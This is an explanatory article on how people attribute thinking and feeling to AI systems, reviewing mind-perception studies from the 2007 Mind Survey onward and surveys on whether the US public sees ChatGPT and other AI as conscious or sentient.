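# How the public attributes experience and cognitive capacities to AI systems

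## What two kinds of mental capacity do people perceive in others?

Mind perception is the process by which people judge what mental capacities a person, animal or thing has. Psychologists study it by asking ordinary adults questions such as whether a frog can make plans or a robot can be afraid, then looking for patterns in the answers. The best-known pattern is that people make separate judgments about whether something can think and whether it can feel. Researchers found this pattern with people, animals and a robot years before chatbots came into everyday use, and much of the research on how the public sees artificial intelligence (AI) now uses this distinction.

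An attribution is a judgement that something has a mental capacity, whether or not it does. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, also use the term for judgements that something lacks one. Either kind of judgement can be wrong. A child may be certain that a toy is lonely, and a motionless patient may be in pain while everyone at the bedside believes otherwise. Studies of attribution therefore provide evidence about the people who judge, but don't establish which capacities a machine has.

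Philosophers study what consciousness itself is, and many distinguish two senses of the word. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as having a toothache. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. For example, a driver who notices a red light can mention it, infer that the cross traffic is about to move, and brake. In people the two usually occur together, since someone with a toothache can also complain about it and call the dentist. The psychologists' split between feeling and thinking looks similar, but it came from ratings in surveys that were not designed to test the philosophers' distinction.

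### The Mind Survey

In the standard study, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page paper in *Science*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) analysed 2,399 completed web surveys from 2,040 people. They noted that researchers had until then generally assumed that things have more or less mind on a single scale.

The surveys covered 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, about either one of 18 mental capacities (which character is more capable of feeling pain?) or one of six personal judgements (which do you like more?). Respondents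 answered on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle.

The researchers analyzed the answers using factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that groups ratings that rise and fall together into a few dimensions. If characters rated high on hunger are also rated high on fear, and those rated low on one are rated low on the other, the two sets of ratings carry much the same information and one dimension can represent both. A loading is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely an item's ratings follow a dimension. When the dimensions are uncorrelated, as they are here, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in the item's ratings that the dimension accounts for.

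Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each of 13 characters one score on each of 18 capacities, then analysed how the capacities correlated across the characters. They found two dimensions, which they named experience and agency. Eleven capacities loaded mainly on experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Seven loaded mainly on agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, later described agency as the capacity to do and experience as the capacity to feel and sense. Other studies use different names for the agency group, and "cognitive capacities" covers them all.

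| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency | Variation shared with experience | Variation shared with agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | 94% | 2% |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | 86% | 10% |
| Thought | .68 | .73 | 46% | 53% |
| Planning | .55 | .82 | 30% | 67% |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | 3% | 94% |

Hunger loads almost entirely on experience. Its loading of .97, squared, is .94, so experience accounts for 94% of the differences between characters in perceived hunger. Its loading on agency is .15, so agency accounts for 2%. For self-control, these figures are reversed. Thought loads almost equally on both dimensions, as do several other items, including consciousness (.71 and .69).

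The headline figures, 88% of the variance for experience and 8% for agency, describe the dimensions before the analysis rotated them. Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variance, and the first dimension extracted accounted for 15.85 of the 18 units and the second for 1.46. Rotation is like turning the axes of a graph while the points stay put, so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one axis. It keeps the total variance explained the same but divides it differently between the dimensions. Squaring and averaging the published loadings, which come from after the rotation, gives about 48% for each dimension. The 88% therefore mostly reflects how far the characters line up on a single scale from less mind to more, and doesn't mean that experience counts for eleven times as much as agency.

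Every character has a score on both dimensions. Harvard University's own account of the study, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, reports that respondents saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. They rated normal adults highest on both and saw the dead woman as having neither. They saw the fetus and the man in a vegetative state as having little agency and middling experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, and at about the level of the dead woman on experience.

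Kismet's agency score, higher than a chimpanzee's, is striking for a robot, but it should be read with caution for two reasons. First, respondents never met Kismet. They saw a photograph and read in a short text that the robot "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and answers with gaze, facial expression and babble, so they had already been told it had some abilities. Second, every answer was a comparison, so the scores show only relative positions. Kismet's low experience score places it below the dog and the infant but does not show how much feeling, if any, people thought it had.

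The respondents were also mostly female (64%), white (78%) and Christian (70%), and their average age was 30. Gray and colleagues compared respondents grouped by age, religion, politics and six other traits. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 12, so the groups mostly agreed. One exception was that Republicans attributed less agency to the robot than Democrats did.

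### Blame and protection

The two dimensions owe much of their later influence to the six personal judgements. Four of these correlated with both dimensions (correlations from .38 to .72). The higher a character scored on either one, the more respondents liked it and the readier they were to save it from destruction, make it happy or credit it with a soul. The other two judgements each correlated mainly with a different dimension.

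In one survey, respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated .82 with agency and only .22 with experience. In another, respondents judged which character they would find it more painful to harm if they had to harm one, and their answers correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected these results with Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. People seem to assign blame based on how well they think a character can plan and control itself, and to avoid harming characters they think can suffer. If so, a robot rated like Kismet would attract some blame but very little protection.

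Each correlation is based on 13 characters and one question, so the values are imprecise. But both contrasts were statistically significant and ran in opposite directions, which would not happen if people perceived minds on a single scale from less to more.

### Body, heart and mind

The main objection to the two-part picture is that nobody who took the Mind Survey had to consider two capacities together. One person ranked the characters on joy and another ranked them on pain. If both put the adults near the top and the dead woman at the bottom, joy and pain will correlate, even though neither person has said whether the two belong together. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argued on these grounds that experience and agency describe how people think beings differ, which may not be how they divide up mental life.

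Their test reversed the earlier design. In the first study, 405 US adults each rated one character, either a beetle or a humanoid robot, on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). The researchers picked these two because people disagree about them, and the pattern of disagreement shows which capacities people link. For example, if participants who grant a robot memory also tend to grant it goals, people link memory with goals. A second study repeated the first with 406 new participants, a third showed people the beetle and the robot together, and a fourth divided 431 people among 21 entities, from a stapler to a human adult.

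All four studies produced the same three groups of capacities. Body included hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, along with free will. Heart included embarrassment, pride and guilt, as well as telling right from wrong and self-restraint. Mind consisted of remembering, seeing, hearing, communicating and working toward a goal. Neither experience nor agency remained a single group. Pain, guilt and seeing are all experiences in a broad sense, but each fell into a different group, and the original agency items were divided between heart and mind.

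Weisman and colleagues tested whether the third dimension came from their new design or from their longer list of capacities, which had 40 items instead of 18. They first repeated the 2007 survey with 248 adults and again found experience and agency, with only pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moving from one dimension to the other. Then they had 549 adults compare pairs of beings, as in the 2007 survey, but on the 40 capacities. They again found two dimensions close to the original ones, so the longer list did not explain the third. Two dimensions appeared when people compared beings, and three when they considered the capacities of a single being. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people may use both schemes, one to sort beings and the other to sort what goes on inside them.

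Describing the robot as low in experience and moderate in agency averages over differences between specific capacities. *Varieties of experience* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2016), an earlier report on three of the four studies, says that participants gave the robot virtually no capacity for bodily sensation, much more for many perceptual and cognitive abilities, and a little even for some social emotions. They rated it higher than the beetle on several capacities. The 2017 paper adds that people quite strongly agreed that a robot can see and sense temperatures, but denied that it has free will or a sense of right and wrong. Participants who agreed that a robot can sense temperatures may have meant only that it can measure them.

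### One dimension, three or five

Tzelios and colleagues had psychology students rate 40 or more entities, including a rock, a virus, Google and the iPhone's Siri, on every capacity in the study. In all four of their studies, most or all of nine methods for counting dimensions supported only a single dimension, which explained between 80% and 85% of the variance. That is close to the 88% in the 2007 data, probably for a similar reason. When the entities range from chairs to human adults, the difference between having no mind and having a full one outweighs all the others. The four studies used only 11 capacities in total, and Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that including more might change the result.

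Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected to the agency dimension in particular, because remembering things and recognizing emotions are not obviously forms of agency. Using larger sets of capacities, Malle repeatedly found three dimensions. The first, affect, includes both bodily needs and emotions. The second, moral and mental regulation, covers values, planning and choice. The third, reality interaction, ranges from perceiving and remembering to communicating. Five dimensions appeared only when participants said which capacities they would *want* a robot to have. Affect then split into negative and positive, and moral cognition separated from social cognition. Malle's three dimensions differ somewhat from those of Weisman and colleagues, because Malle keeps pain and anger together and divides the cognitive capacities, whereas Weisman and colleagues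 put social emotions in their own group.

Recent work on AI has not resolved how many dimensions of mind people perceive. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports three dimensions in its measures of how people see AI, and *Perceived AGI* (2026) calls the number "genuinely unsettled". *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) acknowledges the three-part schemes but uses the two-part one.

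Studies keep separating hunger, pain and fear from memory, planning and the pursuit of goals, however they group the items in between. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of how US adults see the minds of infants and children, found bodily sensation separate from cognition and control in every solution it examined. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, avoided questions about states such as hunger, which hardly suit a machine, and still found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, that correspond to experience and agency. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants' ratings after a game also divided into experience and agency, but morality fell under experience instead of agency.

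Gray and Wegner also ran a small experiment that does not depend on factor analysis. They gave each of 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer: a normal computer but much more powerful; one that could feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions; or one that could plan ahead and control itself. Participants then rated the machine's experience and agency on five-point scales. Those told about one capacity did not infer the other. The computer with feelings was rated 4.53 for experience, compared with 1.03 for the normal computer, but both were rated 1.83 for agency. The computer that could plan was rated 3.97 for agency but still 1.03 for experience.

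People can judge thinking and feeling separately, but outside such tailored descriptions the two judgements tend to move together. In one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, people's judgements of an AI's autonomy correlated at .78 with their judgements of its sentience, meaning its capacity for positive and negative experiences. The findings are least secure in the middle of the range. Whether people say that a machine can "feel" will depend a good deal on whether the question mentions pain, guilt or the temperature of the room.

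## How much thinking and feeling do people attribute to ChatGPT?

In July 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. They published the results in 2024 as *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text to produce text. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 67% chose a number above 1, and the mean rating was 25.56.

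The 67% covers a wide range of views, since someone who chose 2 counts towards it as much as someone who chose 100. In *Tool or conscious entity?*, an article in the student newspaper Imprint, Colombatto explained that the group runs from people who attribute "a little bit of consciousness" to ChatGPT to people who consider it as conscious as a human. Other accounts leave out that range. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites the survey as showing that most participants "claimed that ChatGPT was conscious". Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, also gets the sample wrong, since Colombatto and Fleming surveyed US residents, not only users.

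A rating of 20 is also ambiguous. It could mean that ChatGPT has a little consciousness, that there is a small chance it has any, or that the participant doesn't know and would rather not pick the end of the scale. Colombatto explains the ratings as degrees of consciousness, while Live Science describes them as degrees of confidence. The word "clearly" at both ends of the scale fits the confidence reading at least as well. A mean of about 26 is well below the midpoint under any of these readings.

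### The 2024 follow-up

A year later, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked the same question in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). In July and August 2024 they recruited 500 US adults, matched to the population by age and gender. They excluded 90, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 410.

| | July 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
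| Participants | 300 | 410 |
| Chose 1 | 33% | 43% |
| Chose a number above 1 | 67% | 57% |
| Mean rating, all participants | 25.56 | 21.51 |
| Mean rating, those above 1 (calculated from the rows above) | about 38 | about 37 |

The median in 2024 was 6, so a few high ratings pulled the mean up. The headline figure of 57% also depends on counting every rating of 2 or more. Since the median was 6, counting only ratings of 7 or more would reduce it to at most half of the participants.

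The last row of the table suggests that the mean fell because more people chose the minimum in 2024, since participants who attributed any consciousness to ChatGPT gave about the same average rating in both years. Colombatto and colleagues caution against reading the fall as a trend. Earlier research had linked more use of ChatGPT to higher attributions, so another year of use should have raised the ratings, and they suspect that the samples differed. Their own 2024 data weaken that argument, since chatbot use did not predict attribution that year.

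The 2024 study also added a task in which participants received advice, but this probably didn't cause the drop. Participants who did the task first rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24.18 on average, compared with 18.71 for those who did it after giving their ratings. Because the two surveys sampled different people, they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

### Intelligence and experience

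The 2024 participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten items concerned intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten concerned experience: admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment.

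People see ChatGPT as much more capable of thinking than of feeling. The intelligence items averaged 59.39 and the experience items 12.25, and the average gap was nearly twice the standard deviation of the gap across participants (Cohen's *d* = 1.94). The intelligence average was only a little above the midpoint, though, so people don't see ChatGPT as a complete thinker.

Colombatto and colleagues used principal component analysis to check how the 20 ratings grouped. They found two dimensions, experience (45% of the variance) and intelligence (19%). This is not very surprising, because they had chosen the items from earlier work to represent those two dimensions. The list didn't include hunger, pain or tiredness, so a separate bodily dimension like the one Weisman and colleagues found had little chance of appearing.

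Still, everyone rated the same chatbot, so the grouping can't come from differences between characters, as it did in Gray, Gray and Wegner's 2007 survey. The choice of items also doesn't explain the gap in the averages, because participants could have rated hope as highly as planning.

People's answers to the consciousness question followed their experience ratings much more closely than their intelligence ratings. The regression coefficients were 1.48 for experience and 0.16 for intelligence, with all three measures on the same 100-point scale. The model also included an interaction between experience and intelligence, so 1.48 is not the slope for a typical participant.

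The best model of people's consciousness ratings used their ratings of ChatGPT's experience and intelligence, along with the interaction between the two. The data were about 4.5 times as probable under that model as under one with experience alone, but more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as probable as under one with intelligence alone. If you know how much feeling someone attributes to ChatGPT, also knowing how much intelligence they attribute to it does little to help predict how conscious they will rate it.

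Even so, participants distinguished consciousness from emotion. Their mean rating for consciousness, 21.51, was nine points higher than for the experience items. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that judgements of consciousness blend the two dimensions. Alternatively, some people may doubt that ChatGPT can feel guilt or relief but think it might have a simpler kind of experience, which the ten items did not cover.

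### Who takes ChatGPT's advice?

A common worry is that people who think an AI is conscious will trust it too much. To test this, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, so it was as accurate as the participants were, at about 63%. When the advice conflicted with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

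People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. A rating ten points higher was associated with taking about three percentage points more advice, at least among people who attributed little experience to ChatGPT. Those who attributed more experience to it took slightly less advice. Consciousness ratings had a weak negative correlation with advice-taking (-.10), and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation.

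Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also reported trusting its advice more in general (a correlation of .25), but they were no more likely to follow that advice in the task.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a machine with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. They did not test that explanation, and they note that the pattern might differ for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for emotion could seem like an advantage. At least for factual questions, the study does not support the worry that believing an AI is conscious makes people follow its advice more.

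### Does using AI raise attributions?

In the 2023 survey, the more often people used tools like ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to ChatGPT. The 2024 study measured use of three kinds of AI separately, and only the use of social AI (companionship applications such as Replika and Character AI) was related to consciousness ratings. Each step up an eight-step scale of social AI use, from never to more than once a day, went with a rating 4.5 points higher. The corresponding figures were 0.3 for chatbots such as ChatGPT and -0.02 for digital assistants such as Siri, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

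A smaller South Korean study did find a link between using ordinary chatbots and attributing consciousness to an LLM. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) asked 123 adults how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus, an LLM made by Anthropic, had subjective consciousness. More frequent chatbot users gave higher answers (a rank correlation of .31), as did people who reported knowing more about LLMs (.34).

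Part of the disagreement may come from the analysis, because the 2024 study estimated the three kinds of use together. If people who use companion apps also use chatbots a lot, a link with chatbot use can disappear once the model includes companion use. The samples may matter too. The typical participant in 2024 used a chatbot about once a week, whereas TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that only 33% of US adults used chatbots at all around that time. A sample that matches the country in age and gender can still contain a far larger share of AI users.

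These correlations also don't establish which causes which, because people who already suspect that a chatbot has feelings may be more likely to want one as a companion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides experimental evidence that use itself can change beliefs. Repeated exposure to an AI that sought a relationship with the user raised participants' impression that AI seems conscious by 11 percentage points. It raised their belief that AI really is conscious, or can feel emotions, pleasure and pain, by only about 5 points, and most participants still did not believe it. A single exposure had no detectable effect on that belief. These findings fit the 2024 result for social AI better than the idea that any chatbot use raises attributions.

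Differences in age, education and politics seem to matter less. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% of 1,736 people surveyed in Poland chose a number above the minimum on the same 1–100 scale. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical, and right-leaning respondents attributed slightly more consciousness. The paper argues that limited understanding of how LLMs work probably contributes to these attributions. In the South Korean study, however, people who said they knew more about LLMs thought consciousness more likely. Their knowledge was self-reported, and neither study varied what people knew.

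### Presenting AI as a companion

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a short message can change attributions. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how LLMs learn from data. All participants then rated LLMs on 40 mental capacities, using seven-point scales.

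The ratings formed three groups, which Chen and colleagues called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point, or 9% of the scale's range. It made no detectable difference to physiological ratings, such as whether an LLM can feel tired. The effect on overall ratings remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not lower attributions. Even after the companion video, emotional ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale.

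The "emotional" group also included having thoughts, beliefs, intentions, self-awareness and free will, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that participants thought LLMs had more feelings.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised ratings. The only "emotional" capacities they included were the five just listed, so the replication does not test whether the video changes beliefs about joy or fear. Across all conditions, ratings of the same cognitive capacities were lower than nine months earlier (5.22 compared with 5.58), while emotional ratings hardly changed.

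Participants in the second experiment also answered factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In the companion group, those who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 versus 5.83). The task had no detectable effect on emotional ratings. Seeing a machine make mistakes may lower people's opinion of its thinking without affecting whether they believe it has its own thoughts or free will.

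### What a chatbot's words suggest

Kang and colleagues took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, and three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight cues: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and the expression of a point of view. Then 123 South Korean participants, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each one made the AI seem.

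The researchers ran a separate regression for each participant, to see which cues went with that person's ratings. In 82 of the 123 cases, the cues together predicted the ratings better than chance. They summarized the importance of each cue by counting how many of these 82 people responded to it:

- Self-reflection went with higher ratings for 39 people.
- Expressed emotion went with higher ratings for 35.
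- Knowledge was mainly a negative cue, with a significant effect for 39.

Passages full of facts tended to make the AI seem less conscious, while passages describing its own inner states made it seem more conscious. Empathy had little effect overall, so recognizing someone else's sadness apparently mattered much less than claiming to be sad. This matches the 2007 survey, where recognizing emotions fell mainly under agency and having emotions such as fear and joy fell under experience.

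Kang and colleagues conclude that intelligence and consciousness are "orthogonal dimensions" in how people evaluate AI. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because in the 2024 US study people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT also rated it as slightly more conscious. Displaying knowledge in a passage is also different from being seen as intelligent. A list of facts may leave less room for anything personal.

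No single cue had the same effect on everyone. Even self-reflection had a significant effect for fewer than a third of the 123 participants, and fluent language raised ratings for some people and lowered them for others. Kang and Kim (2026) acknowledge in *AI models as consciousness attributors* that the results come from one South Korean sample, one set of passages and eight cues they chose themselves. The passages were also excerpts from existing conversations, so a reflective passage may have differed from a factual one in other ways. A more direct test would compare versions of the same reply with and without a line about the chatbot's feelings.

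## What do surveys about AI in general find, and why do the figures differ?

In late 2024, 17% of a nationally representative sample of US adults said that a sentient AI already exists, 45% said that none does, and 38% were not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported these figures from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, has run since 2021. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) says the institute ran another wave in 2025, but the 2024 results are still the latest published.

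Ipsos and several other market-research companies recruit the AIMS samples from online panels, aiming to match US census estimates for age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income. The researchers then weight the answers so that people from under-represented groups count for slightly more. The adjustments were small in 2024, when the 1,099 weighted answers carried about as much information as 1,023 unweighted ones. "Nationally representative" therefore means that the sample matches the country on these six traits. It isn't a random draw from the population, and panel members may differ from other people in unmeasured ways.

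AIMS defines its main terms for respondents. Sentience means the capacity for positive and negative experiences. "Robots/AIs" covers much more than the chatbots most people have used. It includes virtual copies of human brains, which nobody has built.

In the Sentience Institute's surveys, the share of respondents who say that a sentient AI exists has hardly changed. It was 18.1% in late 2021, 18.8% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, and these differences are within the margin of error of about three points. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the first and second waves, but the figure did not visibly change.

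### Ratings of thinking and feeling

Respondents also rate how much robots/AIs have each of four capacities, on a scale from 0 to 100. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) gives the averages for 2021 and 2023, along with ratings of large language models from a supplementary 2023 survey.

| Capacity | Robots/AIs, 2021 | Robots/AIs, 2023 | Language models, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
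| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

Every column shows the familiar gap between thinking and feeling. All four ratings of robots/AIs rose by two to four points between 2021 and 2023, but the rise may not have lasted. The four ratings average 45.5 for 2021 and 48.6 for 2023, and the 2024 report gives an average of 45.6 for mind perception. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figure is unweighted and the report doesn't break it down by capacity.

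Language models scored four to nine points lower than robots/AIs on every item. Some of that difference may come from how the surveys were designed. A separate sample rated the language models, and its questionnaire was mostly about risk and safety, whereas the main AIMS questionnaire is mostly about the moral treatment of sentient AI.

These ratings for feeling are much higher than those in the 2024 ChatGPT study, where ten items such as fear, guilt and hope averaged about 12. Asking about language models instead of AI in general narrows the gap by only about four points. The items probably matter more, because "experiencing emotions" is vague enough to cover a machine that recognizes or imitates them, while resentment and relief are harder to attribute to a chatbot. People who had no idea may also have picked a number near the middle, which would raise a low average. Because the two studies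 differ in sample, year and items, their results can't show how much each difference contributed.

The supplement also provides a test of how people group the capacities of a single kind of AI. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, had 1,099 US adults rate language models on 14 capacities and ran a factor analysis. Three dimensions fitted the answers best:

- The largest covered analytical thinking, rationality, friendliness and the understanding of human values.
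- A second covered seeking power, having one's own motivations and deciding one's own goals.
- The third consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions.

Feeling again came out separate from thinking, but it was measured with only two items, which mean nearly the same thing, so it is unsurprising that they grouped together. The second dimension is more informative. In the 2007 survey of 13 characters, planning and self-control grouped with thought, whereas here people who considered language models good at thinking did not necessarily believe that the models wanted anything. Self-awareness loaded about equally on both dimensions (.39 on the first and .38 on the second).

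### "One in five" and "most people"

Journalists could accurately report both that about one in five Americans believe AI is already sentient, based on AIMS, and that most people attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. The second claim is based on studies in which 67% of participants in 2023 and 57% in 2024 chose a number above the minimum.

The easiest way to reconcile the two surveys' figures is to consider the participants who are unsure. AIMS lets them answer "not sure". Colombatto and colleagues' scale from 1 to 100 has no such option, so an unsure participant may choose a low number and be counted in the majority who attribute some consciousness. Adding "yes" and "not sure" in the 2023 AIMS data gives 57.8%, which looks like a very good match for that majority.

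| Existing AI and sample | Yes | Not sure | No | Yes or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI, national sample, 2023 | 18.8% | 39.0% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| ChatGPT, national sample, 2023 | 10% | 37% | 53% | 47% |
| Any AI, national sample, 2024 | 17% | 38% | 45% | 55% |
| Any AI, Prolific sample, 2024 | 11% | 25% | 64% | 36% |

The match is mostly luck, because one set of answers is about any AI and the other is about ChatGPT. The 2023 supplement included a question about ChatGPT by name, and *Public opinion on AI safety AIMS 2023 and 2021 summary* gives the result in the second row. "Yes" and "not sure" add up to 47%, 20 points below the 67% from the same year.

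The last row allows a second check, because Colombatto and colleagues recruited their 2024 participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and Pauketat and colleagues used it for AIMS. They surveyed 1,510 US adults in November and December 2024. In that survey, "yes" and "not sure" add up to only 36%, 21 points below the 57% for ChatGPT. The gap would probably be larger if AIMS had asked about ChatGPT instead of any AI, since people are less inclined to call ChatGPT sentient.

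Uncertainty therefore explains much of the difference, but about 20 percentage points remain unexplained in both years. If the samples are comparable, roughly one person in five would answer "no" to the AIMS question but still rate ChatGPT above 1.

### What the response scale does

Those two answers are consistent. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance that ChatGPT is conscious can say "no" when the choices are yes, no and not sure, and can also choose a point slightly above the minimum on a 100-point scale.

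The best evidence for this comes from a survey in which the same sample answered in both ways. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults on Prolific in May 2024. When asked for the earliest year in which an AI would be more likely than not to have subjective experience, 18% chose 2024. Later, about half of the sample estimated the percentage chance that such an AI already existed. Their median answer was 5%, so at least half of them thought there was some chance.

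One could therefore report from a single survey that fewer than one in five Americans think AI has subjective experience, or that at least half think it might. The questionnaire defined subjective experience more fully between the two questions, which may have shifted some answers. But both questions used the same term and went to the same sample in the same month, and a fuller definition seems unlikely to explain a difference of more than 30 points.

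### Which word, and which AI?

The figures also depend on the word used. In the same question about the earliest year, 59% of the public said that AI was already more likely than not to have intelligence. The figure was 25% for perception and awareness, 18% for subjective experience, 6% for valenced experience (experience that feels good or bad) and 5% for emotions. The same people answered for every capacity, so the differences can't come from sampling.

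This affects the comparison with ChatGPT because AIMS defines sentience as something close to valenced experience, while Colombatto and colleagues asked about conscious experiences of any kind. Someone could think ChatGPT has some faint experience without thinking it enjoys or suffers anything, and would then give a higher answer in the Colombatto study than in AIMS. This difference may explain some of the 20-point gap, and the scale may explain some. The surveys can't separate the two effects because none of them varied both the definition and the scale in the same sample.

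The 18% in Dreksler and colleagues' survey is also close to the AIMS figures of 17% to 19%, but it doesn't confirm them, because the surveys differed in wording and sample. Dreksler and colleagues used a broader term than AIMS did, which raises the figure, and a Prolific sample, which seems to lower it. When Prolific participants answered the AIMS question itself, 11% said yes.

Figures can also depend on whether the question names a particular AI. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, as reported by IT Brief New Zealand, 20% of people thought that some AIs were already sentient, and 10% thought that ChatGPT was. On both questions 37% were not sure, so the share answering "no" was 10 points higher for ChatGPT. If people answered consistently, half of those who believed that some AIs were sentient did not say that ChatGPT was. They may have been thinking of a robot, a system that a company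 was keeping secret, or nothing in particular.

Pauketat criticises most social science models for treating AI as a single thing. Ladak and colleagues instead compared perceptions of mind and morality across 14 AI and 12 non-AI entities in one study. A respondent's answer about "AI" in general depends on which system they have in mind.

### National and Prolific samples

The 2024 comparison of samples isolates the effect of recruitment unusually well because both groups took the same survey in the same two months. For the Prolific sample, Pauketat and colleagues used the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. The two groups' results still differed significantly on 82% of the AIMS items.

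Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample. They also had much more experience with AI. Among them, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample, and 16% had none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48%.

The Prolific sample averaged 40.6 for mind perception, against 45.6 for the national sample. This is surprising given the Prolific sample's greater familiarity with AI, because people in the AIMS data with more exposure to AI tend to attribute more mind to it. Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the gap came from age, income, politics, exposure to AI and other measured traits. Based on these traits, the Prolific sample should have scored about two points higher than the national sample, so about seven points are unexplained. Researchers therefore can't turn a Prolific result into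 a national one by adjusting for the traits that AIMS measures.

Prolific participants were more likely than the national sample to say that sentient AI is possible (41% compared with 35%). They were also less often unsure, both on this question and on the one about existing AI, where the difference was mostly made up by more "no" answers. This may be because people who use AI and take a lot of surveys have more settled opinions about current systems, but AIMS did not test this.

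If the sample has the same effect on other questions, a national sample using the same scale might produce a larger majority than the 57% in the 2024 ChatGPT study.

### Forecasts by AI researchers and the public

Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 AI researchers who had published at leading venues. Their definition of subjective experience required a single point of view on the world and covered perceiving as well as feeling. About half of each group estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, and everyone estimated the chance that none ever would. The table shows the medians.

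| Chance that AI with subjective experience... | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
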